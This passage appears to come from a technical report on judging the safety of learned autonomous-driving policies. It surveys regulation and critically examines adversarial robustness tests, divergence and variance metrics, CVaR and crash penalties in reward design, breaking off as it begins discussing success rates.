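Much therefore depends on how the "competent and careful" standard is interpreted. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists two options in that proposal, a comparison with a reference driver and an assessment of behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs records show that a working party was still reviewing the guidance in September. In October Japan proposed that regulators consider specific requirements for end-to-end learned systems. It said that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.

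The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk and to validate it against acceptance criteria they have defined. The scheme originally allowed only small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, according to an extract on the Norwegian legal site Europalov. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the change removed the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space.

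Britain has two routes to a taxi service that uses automated driving. Wayve's London cars operate under ordinary private hire rules, which require a licensed driver. Since 15 May 2026, companies have also been able to apply for permits that allow trials without a licensed driver. Popa reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that nobody had completed the first stage of that process in London by early September. The main authorisation scheme will take longer. Lightwood, a government minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the safety principles would come before it for approval in 2027.

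The British government considered adding a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it. It expected early deployments to be too small to yield statistically significant results. It also struggled to find a fair benchmark, since safety varies by type of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. And a collision count comes too late to inform the decision to allow the cars on the road. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can verify a numerical target before deployment, but they don't make behavioural tests better at predicting collisions.

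In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which include no general rule for automated driving. The UN text does not automatically change this, but the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for public comments on it in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a consultation in July 2026 that is due to run for a year and may cover safety cases. NHTSA has also asked for permission to reinstate compulsory incident reports for three years, with fewer burdens on companies, but such reports reveal problems only after the cars are on the road. States can also restrict where driverless cars operate.

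China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. This suggests Chinese regulators want broadly the same kinds of evidence, perhaps with more specific tests.

### From a test score to a safety claim

The UN rules leave room for a robustness score as one piece of evidence in a safety case. Someone who wants to argue from the score to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to deploy needs all of the following premises:

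1. **The metric tracks harm.** Policies that score better injure fewer people, or injure them less severely.
2. **The test conditions represent the road.** They include the situations that the car will meet in its domain, in roughly the right proportions or with a correction for the difference.
3. **There are enough trials to bound rare harm.** The results place an upper limit on how often the system will cause serious injuries.
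4. **The bound meets an acceptable standard.** The limit is low enough, and the risk does not fall unfairly on one group.
5. **The tested policy is the one deployed, and the rest of the system holds up.** The sensors, the controller, any runtime safety layer and the people who support the cars all work as the argument assumes.

If one premise is false, the system might still be safe, but the argument from its score does not show that. The European Commission has presented research that bears on the first premise, covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It tested how well simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead achieved an "area under the curve" of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. This supports using following distance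 as a warning sign, but a policy's return or its score under adversarial attack would need separate evidence.

The third premise can hold when the fourth fails, because precise evidence can show that a fleet is unsafe. For example, a very large number of trials might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a fleet injures people twice as often as careful drivers do.

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook, because companies keep changing their software. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage AI development, partly so that updated models would not need fresh approval. This would make frequent improvements practical, but regulators would have to trust the company's process to catch a bad update. Britain has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicles that use it. One approval could then cover several car models, but according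 to the British paper, the requirements may be hard to divide and legal responsibility could become unclear.

A hypothetical shuttle company tests its driving policy in a simulator that covers every street of a small town. The company measures expected injuries. The simulated traffic, weather and sensor faults closely match the real ones. After an enormous number of runs, the upper limit on the rate of serious injuries is well below the rate for careful human drivers, and pedestrians are as well protected as passengers. The first four premises hold for this policy.

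A week before launch, trial passengers complain that the shuttle waits too long behind stopped buses. The engineers retrain the network, check a few hundred runs and install the new version. The shuttle now passes stopped buses quickly, and it hits a child who runs out from in front of a bus. The fifth premise failed because the company gathered its evidence on the old network and deployed a different one.

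## Robustness and adversarial performance

A robustness score may belong in a safety case, but the word "robust" means little unless the claim specifies what is robust to what. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as the relative stability of a target when a modifier changes in specified ways. For a driving policy, the target might be the chosen action, the return or the number of collisions. The modifier might be the camera image, the grip of the tyres or the behaviour of other drivers. A complete claim also includes a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change. For example, a company might claim that the collision rate at a junction stays below one in a million crossings when every distance reading is wrong by up to half a metre.

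The same driving policy can be rated fragile if testers measure how stable its actions are and robust if they count collisions. A good policy slows down in fog, for example, so its actions change a great deal, but because it slows down, its collision rate may hardly change.

### What changes, and who chooses the change

Random noise disturbs observations without regard to the policy. A tester might add a few centimetres of error to each distance reading, in either direction, and the errors would largely cancel out over a second of driving. In a worst-case test, an adversary, usually a program that can query the policy or has a copy of it, picks the errors that degrade that policy's driving the most. These errors may be no larger than the random ones.

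Changed dynamics leave the observations accurate but alter how the car responds, as ice or worn brakes would. With adversarial traffic, the sensors and the car work normally, but a simulated driver tries to cause a crash, perhaps by cutting in and braking. Such tests need rules about what the simulated driver may do, because if it may ram the car from behind at any speed, every policy fails and the tester learns nothing about them.

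A policy that copes with random disturbances can still fail when an adversary chooses the same kind of disturbance. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a simulated speedway, then tested them with either random interference or a trained adversary taking one action for every ten of the policy's own. Their safety score started at zero and lost 2.5 points when the car was damaged or got stuck. A policy trained with random interference scored −0.4 under random interference and −2.0 against the adversary. A policy trained against an adversary scored −0.1 in both tests. Pan and colleagues explain that causing a crash takes several actions in the same direction, which random interference rarely produces.

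### Training against an adversary

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected return *G*. Robust reinforcement learning adds an adversary, which chooses a disturbance Δ from the set *B* that the budget allows:

max over π of [ min over Δ in *B* of E[*G*(π, Δ)] ]

In max-min training, an adversary selects the disturbance that most reduces each policy's expected return, and training selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 points undisturbed and 2 in its worst case, while a cautious one earns 7 and 6. Max-min training selects the cautious policy, whereas ordinary training would select the fast one.

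The answer depends on the adversary's budget, *B*. If the budget lets the adversary force a crash whatever the policy does, all policies look equally bad. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that disturbances compound over a run, so attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, while attacks that are too weak produce little robustness. In practice, neither search is exhaustive. Two neural networks take turns improving, so the "worst case" is only the worst that the adversary has found so far.

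Adversarial training can also make a policy worse. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to keep or change lanes on an empty road while an adversary altered the acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum. They then tested the policies under changed dynamics, such as a limit on how quickly the steering could turn. Most of the adversarially trained policies drove less efficiently and less safely than a policy trained without an adversary. The adversaries had nearly always applied the largest disturbance allowed, and the policies had become too cautious, got stuck at a poor level early in training, or adapted only to the maximum disturbance. The one clear success came from rewarding the adversary for staying below its limit and training each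 side against the other's average past behaviour.

### A policy that its designers called trustworthy

In 2024, He and colleagues reported an unusually complete set of results for their method. They equate trustworthiness with policy robustness and collision safety. Their policy drives a car on a simulated highway. It receives 15 numbers describing the car's own motion and lane and the relative distance and speed of the six nearest vehicles. It chooses among five actions: accelerate, decelerate, carry on as before, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. The reward favours speed and penalises collisions and fast lane changes.

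The adversary is a second network that trains alongside the policy. The two networks compete over this objective:

max over π, min over Δ of E[ Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ + β*J*_Δ ], where *J*_Δ = (α − 1)*J*ₒ + α*J*_d

Here *J*ₒ measures how far a disturbed observation shifts the policy's action probabilities, and *J*_d estimates the return under disturbed dynamics. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, so α − 1 is negative, and an adversary that minimises *J*_Δ pushes *J*ₒ up and *J*_d down. The weight β sets how much these terms count relative to the ordinary reward. The "dynamics" disturbance is more abstract than physical changes such as ice or worn brakes. It is a set of probabilities that multiplies the policy's estimates of each action's value, so *J*_d in effect estimates the return if the adversary picked the action.

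For *J*ₒ, He and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the probabilities of the five actions with accurate observations, *Q* the probabilities under attack, and *M* the average of the two. Then:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*a*) log₂[*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*a*) log₂[*Q*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)]

The divergence is 0 if the attack changes nothing and 1 if the policy switches entirely to actions it would never otherwise take. The study also uses this divergence to measure robustness, where lower is better, so training directly rewards the policy for lowering the metric later used to evaluate it.

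The researchers trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 400 runs each, in traffic of normal density. They then tested it at half, the same and double that density. Three of the four comparison policies came from the standard reinforcement learning algorithms D3QN, PPO and SAC. The fourth came from OARL, an earlier method that also trains against disturbed observations. The test attacks altered only observations and came from the trained adversary, the kind of opponent the new policy had faced throughout its training. The researchers judged robustness to changed dynamics by how little returns varied between test conditions.

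The table gives collisions per ten test runs, first without and then with attacks, and the divergence under attack in dense traffic.

| Policy | Low density | Normal density | High density | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 0.68 → 3.70 | 1.02 → 4.68 | 2.84 → 6.24 | 0.22 |
| PPO | 0.88 → 7.86 | 1.32 → 9.02 | 4.24 → 9.92 | 0.25 |
| SAC | 0.06 → 1.30 | 0.28 → 4.14 | 0.72 → 6.42 | 0.41 |
| OARL | 0.02 → 0.22 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 2.18 → 1.58 | 0.0013 |
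| New policy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Under attack in dense traffic, the PPO policy crashed in almost every run, while the new policy never crashed. The difference is impressive, but the limited number of simulated runs could have missed rarer crashes. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from robustness, because the new policy had a safety mask, a fixed rule that removes actions it classes as dangerous, and He and colleagues did not test the mask and the adversarial training separately. They credit the mask with the fall in collisions during training.

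The policies then had to merge from a slip road into dense traffic, a task none of them had trained on. Without attacks, all five methods succeeded in at least 96 per cent of runs. With attacks, the new policy still merged every time, compared with 99 per cent for OARL, 94 for SAC, 91 for PPO and 87 for D3QN. The new policy was also faster, averaging 24 metres per second against 17 for OARL. This is better evidence than the highway test that the new policy can handle an unfamiliar layout, but the other vehicles followed a standard traffic model that was not designed to cause crashes.

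### Steady actions and safe actions

A policy that never moves the car and one that always accelerates both have a divergence of zero, the best possible score, because neither responds to its sensors. The one that always accelerates will still drive into the first stationary car in its lane.

The highway results are a less extreme example. In dense traffic without attacks, OARL crashed three times as often as SAC, although SAC's divergence under attack was about 300 times as large. Under attack, SAC crashed four times as often as OARL. Divergence was a fair indication of how much harm the attack added, but not of how dangerous the policy was without an attack.

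The measure also doesn't account for how dangerous a change of action is. If a policy on an empty road switches from accelerating with probability 1 to holding its speed with probability 1, the divergence is 1, even though nobody is in danger. A serious change can produce a much smaller value, as happened when He and colleagues ran their policies in a real vehicle.

The test used Hunter, a low-speed vehicle with lidar and cameras, in an empty 8 by 8 metre laboratory space. Each policy drove from one side to the other at roughly walking pace for 150 time steps, or five seconds at 30 decisions a second. Every policy drove straight when its observations were not attacked. When attacks began at step 75, all five trained copies of D3QN and all five of SAC turned off course, as did four of the five PPO copies and one of the five OARL copies. All five copies of the new policy continued straight.

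He and colleagues published the action probabilities behind two of these drives. The attack lowered the probability D3QN gave to "accelerate" from 34 to 15 per cent and raised the probability of "turn right" from 13 to 38 per cent. The formula gives a divergence of only about 0.08 for the full set of probabilities, even though the most likely action changed from accelerating to turning right.

The new policy gave "accelerate" a probability of almost exactly 100 per cent both before and during the attack. This was a good choice in an empty room, but a policy that always accelerates would have produced the same result, so the test could not show whether the new policy would respond to an obstacle. The test did show that the network runs fast enough on a vehicle's own computer, and that an attack which diverted other policies did not divert this one. The simulated merging task is better evidence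 that the policy uses what it observes.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of policies, attacks and defences, and reported how much of its undisturbed return each policy kept. A PPO policy on a simulated highway kept exactly 1.000 of its return under every attack, with every defence. The defences alter the observations, and four of them cut the return of a SAC policy on the same highway to 55 per cent or less. The PPO policy's perfect score is suspect because a policy that made little use of its observations would produce the same result, although the benchmark does not establish the cause.

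In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, a different PPO policy scored well above 1 under attack. Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because the policy was so weak that small disturbances sometimes improved its landings by accident.

### Adversaries that aim for collisions

An adversary that tries to lower the return can succeed merely by slowing the car down, because the reward usually covers speed and comfort as well as safety. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its adversary one point for a collision and nothing for anything else. This makes the contest "general-sum", meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The adversary also plans ahead, so that several small errors can add up to a crash.

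The driving policy was trained to choose actions that had a low estimated risk of collision when the observations were accurate and that stayed similar when the adversary disturbed the observations. The task was a left turn across oncoming traffic, and the policy controlled only the car's acceleration. Over 200 test runs, the policy succeeded every time without attacks. Its success rate was 74.5 per cent with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and 87.2 per cent with a budget of 0.05.

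The strongest comparison policy, DARRL, came from another 2024 paper by He, Huang and Lv, which also had "trustworthy" in its title. Its success rate fell from 98.5 per cent without attacks to 57.3 and 68.2 per cent at the same two budgets. A policy that its designers had presented as trustworthy therefore failed in about a third or more of its left turns against a new adversary built by other researchers. The new method's reported gain of 27.9 per cent over DARRL at the larger budget is relative, and the absolute difference in success rates is 19 percentage points.

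Both methods did better when the adversary had a larger budget, which is odd. For a fixed policy, worst-case performance cannot improve as the budget grows, because the adversary can still make the smaller changes. Unless Fan and colleagues retrained the policies for each budget, the adversary with the larger budget must have missed stronger attacks, so the scores overstate worst-case performance.

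The budgets are also hard to picture because they limit changes to the numbers that enter the network. Suppose a network receives distances of up to 200 metres on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.05 then lets the adversary make an oncoming car appear up to ten metres closer or farther away than it is, which is a significant error for a driver deciding whether to turn.

Several of the same researchers changed the threat again in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, January 2026). They argue that danger on the road is concentrated in a few critical moments, so an adversary that interferes at every step is unrealistic and distorts training. Their adversary could interfere in at most five of a run's 30 steps and had to learn when to do so. Because this produced few examples of attacks, they drew half of each training batch from attacked steps.

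In the same kind of left turn, the resulting policy never collided without attacks. It collided in 3.67 per cent of runs at an attack budget of 0.03, 4.40 per cent at 0.05 and 38.67 per cent at 0.07. If the tests had stopped at 0.05, the policy would have looked almost immune. Without attacks, it also drove about 15 per cent more slowly than PPO. Wei and colleagues consider this a justified trade-off in a safety-critical task, and they may be right, but some of the gain in robustness may come from generally cautious driving.

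### Robust to one adversary

The two studies used the same traffic simulator and several of the same comparison methods, so their success rates at a budget of 0.05 can be compared. The SAC_Lag and FNI methods include safety in training but do not train against attacks.

| Method | Fan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| FNI | 7.0% | 23.3% |
| SAC_Lag | 4.8% | 48.2% |
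| DARRL | 68.2% | 42.2% |

DARRL is far more robust than SAC_Lag in one study and slightly less robust in the other. The studies used different adversaries and apparently different trained policies, since DARRL's success rate without attacks was 98.5 per cent in the first and 81.7 per cent in the second. Mohan and colleagues see such disagreement as a general problem in the field, where most researchers test with their own attacks, budgets and measures.

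Robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another, even when both affect the same observations. Wei and colleagues trained a version of their policy against an adversary that interfered at every step. This version collided more often than the original when attacks were sparse or absent, which they attribute to too little undisturbed driving during training. The original policy also collided less often under constant attack, although it completed slightly fewer turns.

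Fan and colleagues found a similar gap between chosen errors and random ones. DARRL was trained against worst-case observations, but random noise occasionally shifted its actions more than the newer policy's. They also measured how strongly each policy reacted to small changes around a few ordinary observations. Of the comparison policies, the one trained with the TD3 algorithm reacted least, but it completed only about 5 per cent of its turns under the planned attacks at a budget of 0.05. Fan and colleagues conclude that "local smoothness does not guarantee overall robustness". Small errors at successive steps can move the car into situations that testing single moments does not cover.

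Some disturbances fall outside the usual budgets. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied policies that combine several kinds of sensor data and assume that all of it describes the same instant. Their adversary delays one kind of data, so the policy combines genuine readings from different moments. In a driving simulator, the attack caused more than twice the collision rate of the strongest earlier method against a PPO policy, with 17.8 per cent fewer attempts. It also worked against a policy that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. A limit on how far each number may change would describe this threat poorly, since a delay can alter many numbers at once, and by a large amount if the scene is changing quickly.

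### Worst cases on real roads

The adversary in these studies can adjust the errors it introduces from moment to moment in response to the policy. Doing the same to a real car would require access to its data while it drove. Physical attacks instead use altered objects or the movements of other vehicles, but Fan and colleagues describe these as costly, sensitive to conditions and often hard to generalise. A company might therefore argue that a poor score under digital attack has little relevance to its cars.

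That argument is only partly convincing, because errors can occur without an attacker. A misaligned sensor shifts every distance in the same direction, and an overloaded computer can deliver old data. Such faults are more systematic than random noise, and some of them may resemble what an adversary would choose. Ordinary failures can also be much larger than the usual perturbation budgets, as when perception misses a cyclist completely. A worst-case test with a small budget can therefore be too harsh, because it includes combinations of errors that never happen, and too lenient, because it leaves out common failures.

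Engineers can make the threats more realistic by basing budgets on recorded sensor errors, or by limiting changes in dynamics to a few physical quantities, such as grip and vehicle mass. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that the second approach often gives more plausible disturbances. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked policies trained on recorded driving at real intersections, arguing that purely virtual tests miss features of real data that affect robustness. However, their tests ran offline, without a car on the road.

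Even for realistic disturbances, estimating risk requires knowing how often they occur. Fan and colleagues' policy collided in 25.5 per cent of left turns under attack at a budget of 0.03. If disturbances that bad affected one turn in a million, they would cause about one collision in every four million turns, but if they affected one turn in a thousand, they would cause about one in every 4,000. The adversarial test does not measure this frequency. Engineers would not need it if they knew that no disturbance within a realistic budget leads to a crash, but an adversary's failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

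The best argument for adversarial testing is that it finds faults, which can be worth fixing before anyone knows how common they are. Suppose an adversary finds that a policy pulls out in front of an oncoming van whenever the van's reported speed is slightly too low. Engineers can replay the case, look for the cause and check whether real sensors make that error. Random testing might take a very long time to produce the same case. Ma and colleagues point out that dangerous runs are rare when a simulator draws from its natural range of conditions, which is why they and others turned to adversaries.

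Adversarial testing gives stronger evidence that a policy is unsafe than that it is safe. A crash that could plausibly happen on the road counts against the policy, however the tester found it. If the test finds no crashes, the strength of that evidence depends on how capable the adversary was, and a policy trained against one adversary may have learned to handle only that adversary's behaviour. A company would therefore learn more by giving the repaired policy to testers who build a new adversary than by repeating the old test.

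The repaired policy also needs retesting in ordinary traffic, because a defence can do more damage than the attack. In Mohan, Kriegl and Schön's highway simulation, attacks barely affected the SAC policy, but one defence, designed to detect suspicious observations and replace them with earlier ones, reduced its return by more than 80 per cent.

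## Return and its variance

Besides testing their policies against attacks, He and colleagues measured how much the returns varied. They offered the new policy's small variation as evidence that it is robust to changes in its environment. A car that drives equally well in light and heavy traffic is presumably better than one that copes only with light traffic. But variance measures only how far returns spread around their average, and slow traffic can produce the same spread as a fatal crash.

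### Mean, variance and the worst cases

Suppose a tester runs a policy *n* times and records the returns *G*₁ to *G*ₙ. Their mean *M* and variance *s*² are:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ *G*ᵢ

*s*² = (1/*n*) Σ (*G*ᵢ − *M*)²

The standard deviation, *s*, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the return. Squaring removes the sign of each deviation, so a run with a return above the mean raises the variance as much as one equally far below it.

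Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst cases. The tester chooses a fraction α, such as the worst 10 per cent, sorts the returns from lowest to highest, and averages the lowest *m* = α*n* of them:

CVaR_α = (1/*m*) (*G*₍₁₎ + *G*₍₂₎ + … + *G*₍ₘ₎)

*RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that scores each candidate path under several predicted futures. The paper uses this formula with *m* rounded up. The measure comes from finance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adopted it for market risk in 2014, according to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017).

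Two hypothetical policies can have the same mean return, 99, and the same standard deviation, about 31.6, even though only one of them ever crashes. Policy A has a return of 100 in 999 of every 1,000 runs and crashes in the other, for a return of −900. Policy B never crashes, but its return is 130.6 in light traffic and 67.4 in heavy traffic, with half of its runs in each.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
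|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99 | 99 |
| Standard deviation | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 90 | 67.4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 67.4 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | −900 | 67.4 |

Unlike the mean and standard deviation, CVaR distinguishes these policies, but its ranking of them depends on α. When α is 10 per cent, the policy that crashes looks better, because CVaR averages the one crash in 100 runs with good runs. That policy ranks lower only when α is below about 3 per cent.

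The test also has to be long enough to include a crash. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a study of policies trained to keep their costs within a budget, evaluates each policy over 100 runs and averages the worst ten. Policy A would complete 100 runs without crashing about nine times in ten. In those tests, its standard deviation would be zero and its CVaR a perfect 100.

Some designers subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, or add it to the expected cost, so that the policy avoids gambles. Majumdar and Pavone's paper gives an example where this fails. One controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs. Another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances, so it is worse in the first case and equal in the rest. Adding mean and variance gives 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 for the better controller and 2.75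 + 0.6875 ≈ 3.44 for the worse one. A robot that minimised this sum would choose the worse controller, because its best outcome is less good, which brings its costs closer together. CVaR never assigns a higher risk to a controller whose cost is equal or lower under every disturbance. *RiSE-Drive* ranks paths by their mean, with deductions for a poor CVaR and for spread, and the deduction for spread could in principle penalise a path for an unusually good best case.

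### The price of a crash

All of these figures depend on scoring a crashed run as −900. If the designer scored it as 0, Policy A would have a mean of 99.9, a standard deviation of 3.2 and a CVaR of 90 for the worst 1 per cent. It would then beat Policy B on all three measures, but would crash just as often.

Even −900 is a small penalty for a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) proposes testing a reward function by finding its indifference point, the crash probability at which driving earns the same expected return as leaving the car parked. If a parked car earns 0, a safe trip 100 and a crash −900, that point is one crash in ten trips. To move it to one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to set the crash reward to about −100 million. Policy A's mean return would then be −99,900, which is low enough to reject it without using CVaR.

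Knox and colleagues applied such tests to published driving research. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

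The reward used by He and colleagues has the same flaw. At a speed of *v* metres per second, each time step gives a reward of e^(*v*/35 − 1), and a collision gives a penalty of 0.5 + *v*/100. At 30 metres per second, the collision penalty is 0.80, less than the 0.87 reward for a single step. A crash reduces the return mainly by ending the run, which removes all later rewards. A parked car collects 0.37 per step, or about 74 over a full run of 200 steps. A car that drives at 30 metres per second and crashes halfway through collects more, about 86.

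People often defend small crash penalties by arguing that a policy which still drives badly would respond to a large one by refusing to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually as the policy improves. This defence concerns training, and a tester can score the finished policy with a different function that gives a crash a realistic cost. Majumdar and Pavone, in arguing for CVaR, assume that somebody has already expressed all costs in money.

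### Runs, training seeds and test conditions

A variance, like an average, means little unless the reader knows what varied. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners out of 100 on recorded driving scenes, *SUV* (2026) evaluated one trained planner six times with the same seed and got 90.84 every time. Across the benchmark's 12,146 scenes, however, the same planner's scores had a standard deviation of 17.84. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) trained another planner five times with different seeds, and the five average NAVSIM scores had a standard deviation of 0.29.

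Training seeds matter far more in some experiments. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained policies with one method and different seeds in a driving simulator, then tested each policy over 50 runs. On the hardest setting, the share of runs that ended in catastrophe ranged from 0 to 48 per cent across seeds. A car uses only one policy, so the average across seeds doesn't show how often that policy fails. A developer could pick the policy with no catastrophes, but would have to test it again on new runs, because the best result of a large batch is partly luck.

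Fixing the random seed doesn't always make a result repeatable either. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran the same command twice in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulator's physics engine diverged. The study therefore treats every run as an independent draw, even when the seed is the same.

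In the speedway experiments by Pan and colleagues, "variance" instead means the disagreement among the network's ten estimates of an action's return. Training steers the policy away from actions on which the estimates disagree. Disagreement can be a useful sign that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. But the estimates share most of one network and can all be wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe.

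Test conditions, such as traffic density, add their own variation. If *c* is the condition and the tester gives each condition equal weight, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(*G*) = E[Var(*G* | *c*)] + Var(E[*G* | *c*])

Here E[Var(*G* | *c*)] is the average variance within a condition, and Var(E[*G* | *c*]) is the variance of the conditions' mean returns. If a policy earns exactly 180 in every run on an empty road and exactly 20 in every run on a busy one, all the variance in its return is between conditions. Anyone claiming that a policy is robust to environmental change has to address this between-condition variance.

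### A robustness figure recalculated

For the six highway conditions (three traffic densities, each with and without attacks), He and colleagues report a "mean square deviation" of returns. The figures match the average of the six standard deviations *within* conditions. For PPO, for example, the paper's results give:

(11.10 + 21.00 + 16.15 + 16.70 + 27.04 + 4.64) / 6 = 16.11

Unlike this calculation, the standard deviation of the six mean returns compares conditions with one another. Readers can compute it from the same published results.

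| Policy | Lowest and highest mean return | Figure in the paper | Standard deviation of the six means |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 2.3 and 151.6 | 31.23 | 60.8 |
| PPO | 6.5 and 179.0 | 16.11 | 66.5 |
| SAC | 29.2 and 174.4 | 39.60 | 50.6 |
| OARL | 158.2 and 190.5 | 12.73 | 11.6 |
| New policy | 175.3 and 189.9 | 7.50 | 4.8 |

The new policy is still the steadiest and OARL is still second, so the paper's main comparison holds. The order of the other three reverses. PPO's mean return falls from 179 in the easiest condition to 6.5 in the hardest, even though PPO is much less sensitive to its environment than SAC by the published figure.

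PPO's returns had their smallest standard deviation, 4.64, in dense traffic with attacks, where it averaged 9.92 collisions per ten runs. That standard deviation was also the smallest of any policy in that condition. The crashes kept PPO's returns consistently low, which improved its robustness figure.

The merging test has the same problem. The paper's figures are again averages of the standard deviations within conditions, and PPO's 7.15 looks good compared with SAC's 20.51. Under attack, PPO's returns had a standard deviation of only 2.57, the smallest in the test, but its average speed had dropped from 16.9 to 3.4 metres per second and its mean return of 75 was about what a stationary car would get.

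*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) recommends dividing measures of spread by the policy's typical performance, because the two tend to grow together. This helps on the highway, where dividing by the mean return gives PPO 0.72 in dense traffic with attacks and 0.06 in light traffic without them. The dense-traffic condition looked the steadiest before the division and is the least steady after it. Dividing helps less in the merging test, where PPO under attack gets 0.03 and still looks steadier than OARL, which was driving five times as fast. Readers need the mean return, the speed and the collision count alongside any measure of spread. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* likewise judges a policy's worst cases together with its return.

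The standard deviations within conditions are hard to interpret on their own. They pool policies from five training seeds, so a large value could mean every policy is erratic or only one is bad. Each data point is also an average over ten runs. If the runs are independent, averaging shrinks the spread by a factor of about three, which makes a single disastrous run harder to see.

### Uses of low variance, and how to report it

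Low variance in return across training seeds makes research easier to reproduce and development cheaper, because engineers don't need to train dozens of copies to find a good one. It also makes the results of retraining for an update more predictable. Low variance across runs of a single policy makes journey times and ride quality more predictable, and it lets testers estimate the mean return from fewer runs. It does not guarantee that other road users can predict the car's movements.

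Good average performance doesn't guarantee consistent performance. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot-control tasks and ran every finished policy 30 times. The two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on reliability after training. The researchers recommend reporting both the spread of results and the worst cases for each task. They prefer to measure spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and they measure the worst cases with conditional value at risk (CVaR).

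Recommendations on the number of training seeds differ widely. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, chose ten because adding seeds beyond five narrowed its confidence intervals only slowly on most tasks. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 for each algorithm and task, because with fewer seeds the usual "95 per cent" intervals miss the true value too often. Results from *CRAX* partly support this concern. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to agree and gave a narrow interval, but the results from 17 more seeds contradicted it.

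*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that produced a very poor policy in about 5 per cent of training runs. A researcher who trained it ten times would see only good policies about 60 per cent of the time, and would then overestimate the average return and underestimate its variation. The paper also distinguishes confidence intervals, which show how precisely the mean is known and shrink as runs accumulate, from tolerance intervals. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of the individual policies, so it does not shrink to nothing with more runs. A company that will deploy one policy needs the tolerance interval more, although an interval that covers 90 per cent of policies can still leave out the dangerous ones.

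*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals and whole distributions of scores, which would also help with driving policies. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This is sensible for comparing algorithms across many games, some trivial and some nearly impossible. Patterson and colleagues object to using it to exclude failures, because some of the policies it would discard had learned to jump off a simulated cliff in every run. Policy A's interquartile mean is 100 and its interquartile range is zero, whatever penalty the designer assigns to the crash.

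## Success rates and driving scores

Each laboratory writes its own reward function, so returns from two papers are rarely comparable. Public benchmarks solve that problem by giving every policy the same routes and scoring rule. Their designers still have to decide which failures count, how much a collision lowers the score, and how much credit to give for progress along the route.

### Scoring a route by hand

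The success rate is the simplest of these measures:

success rate = runs completed without a counted failure / all runs

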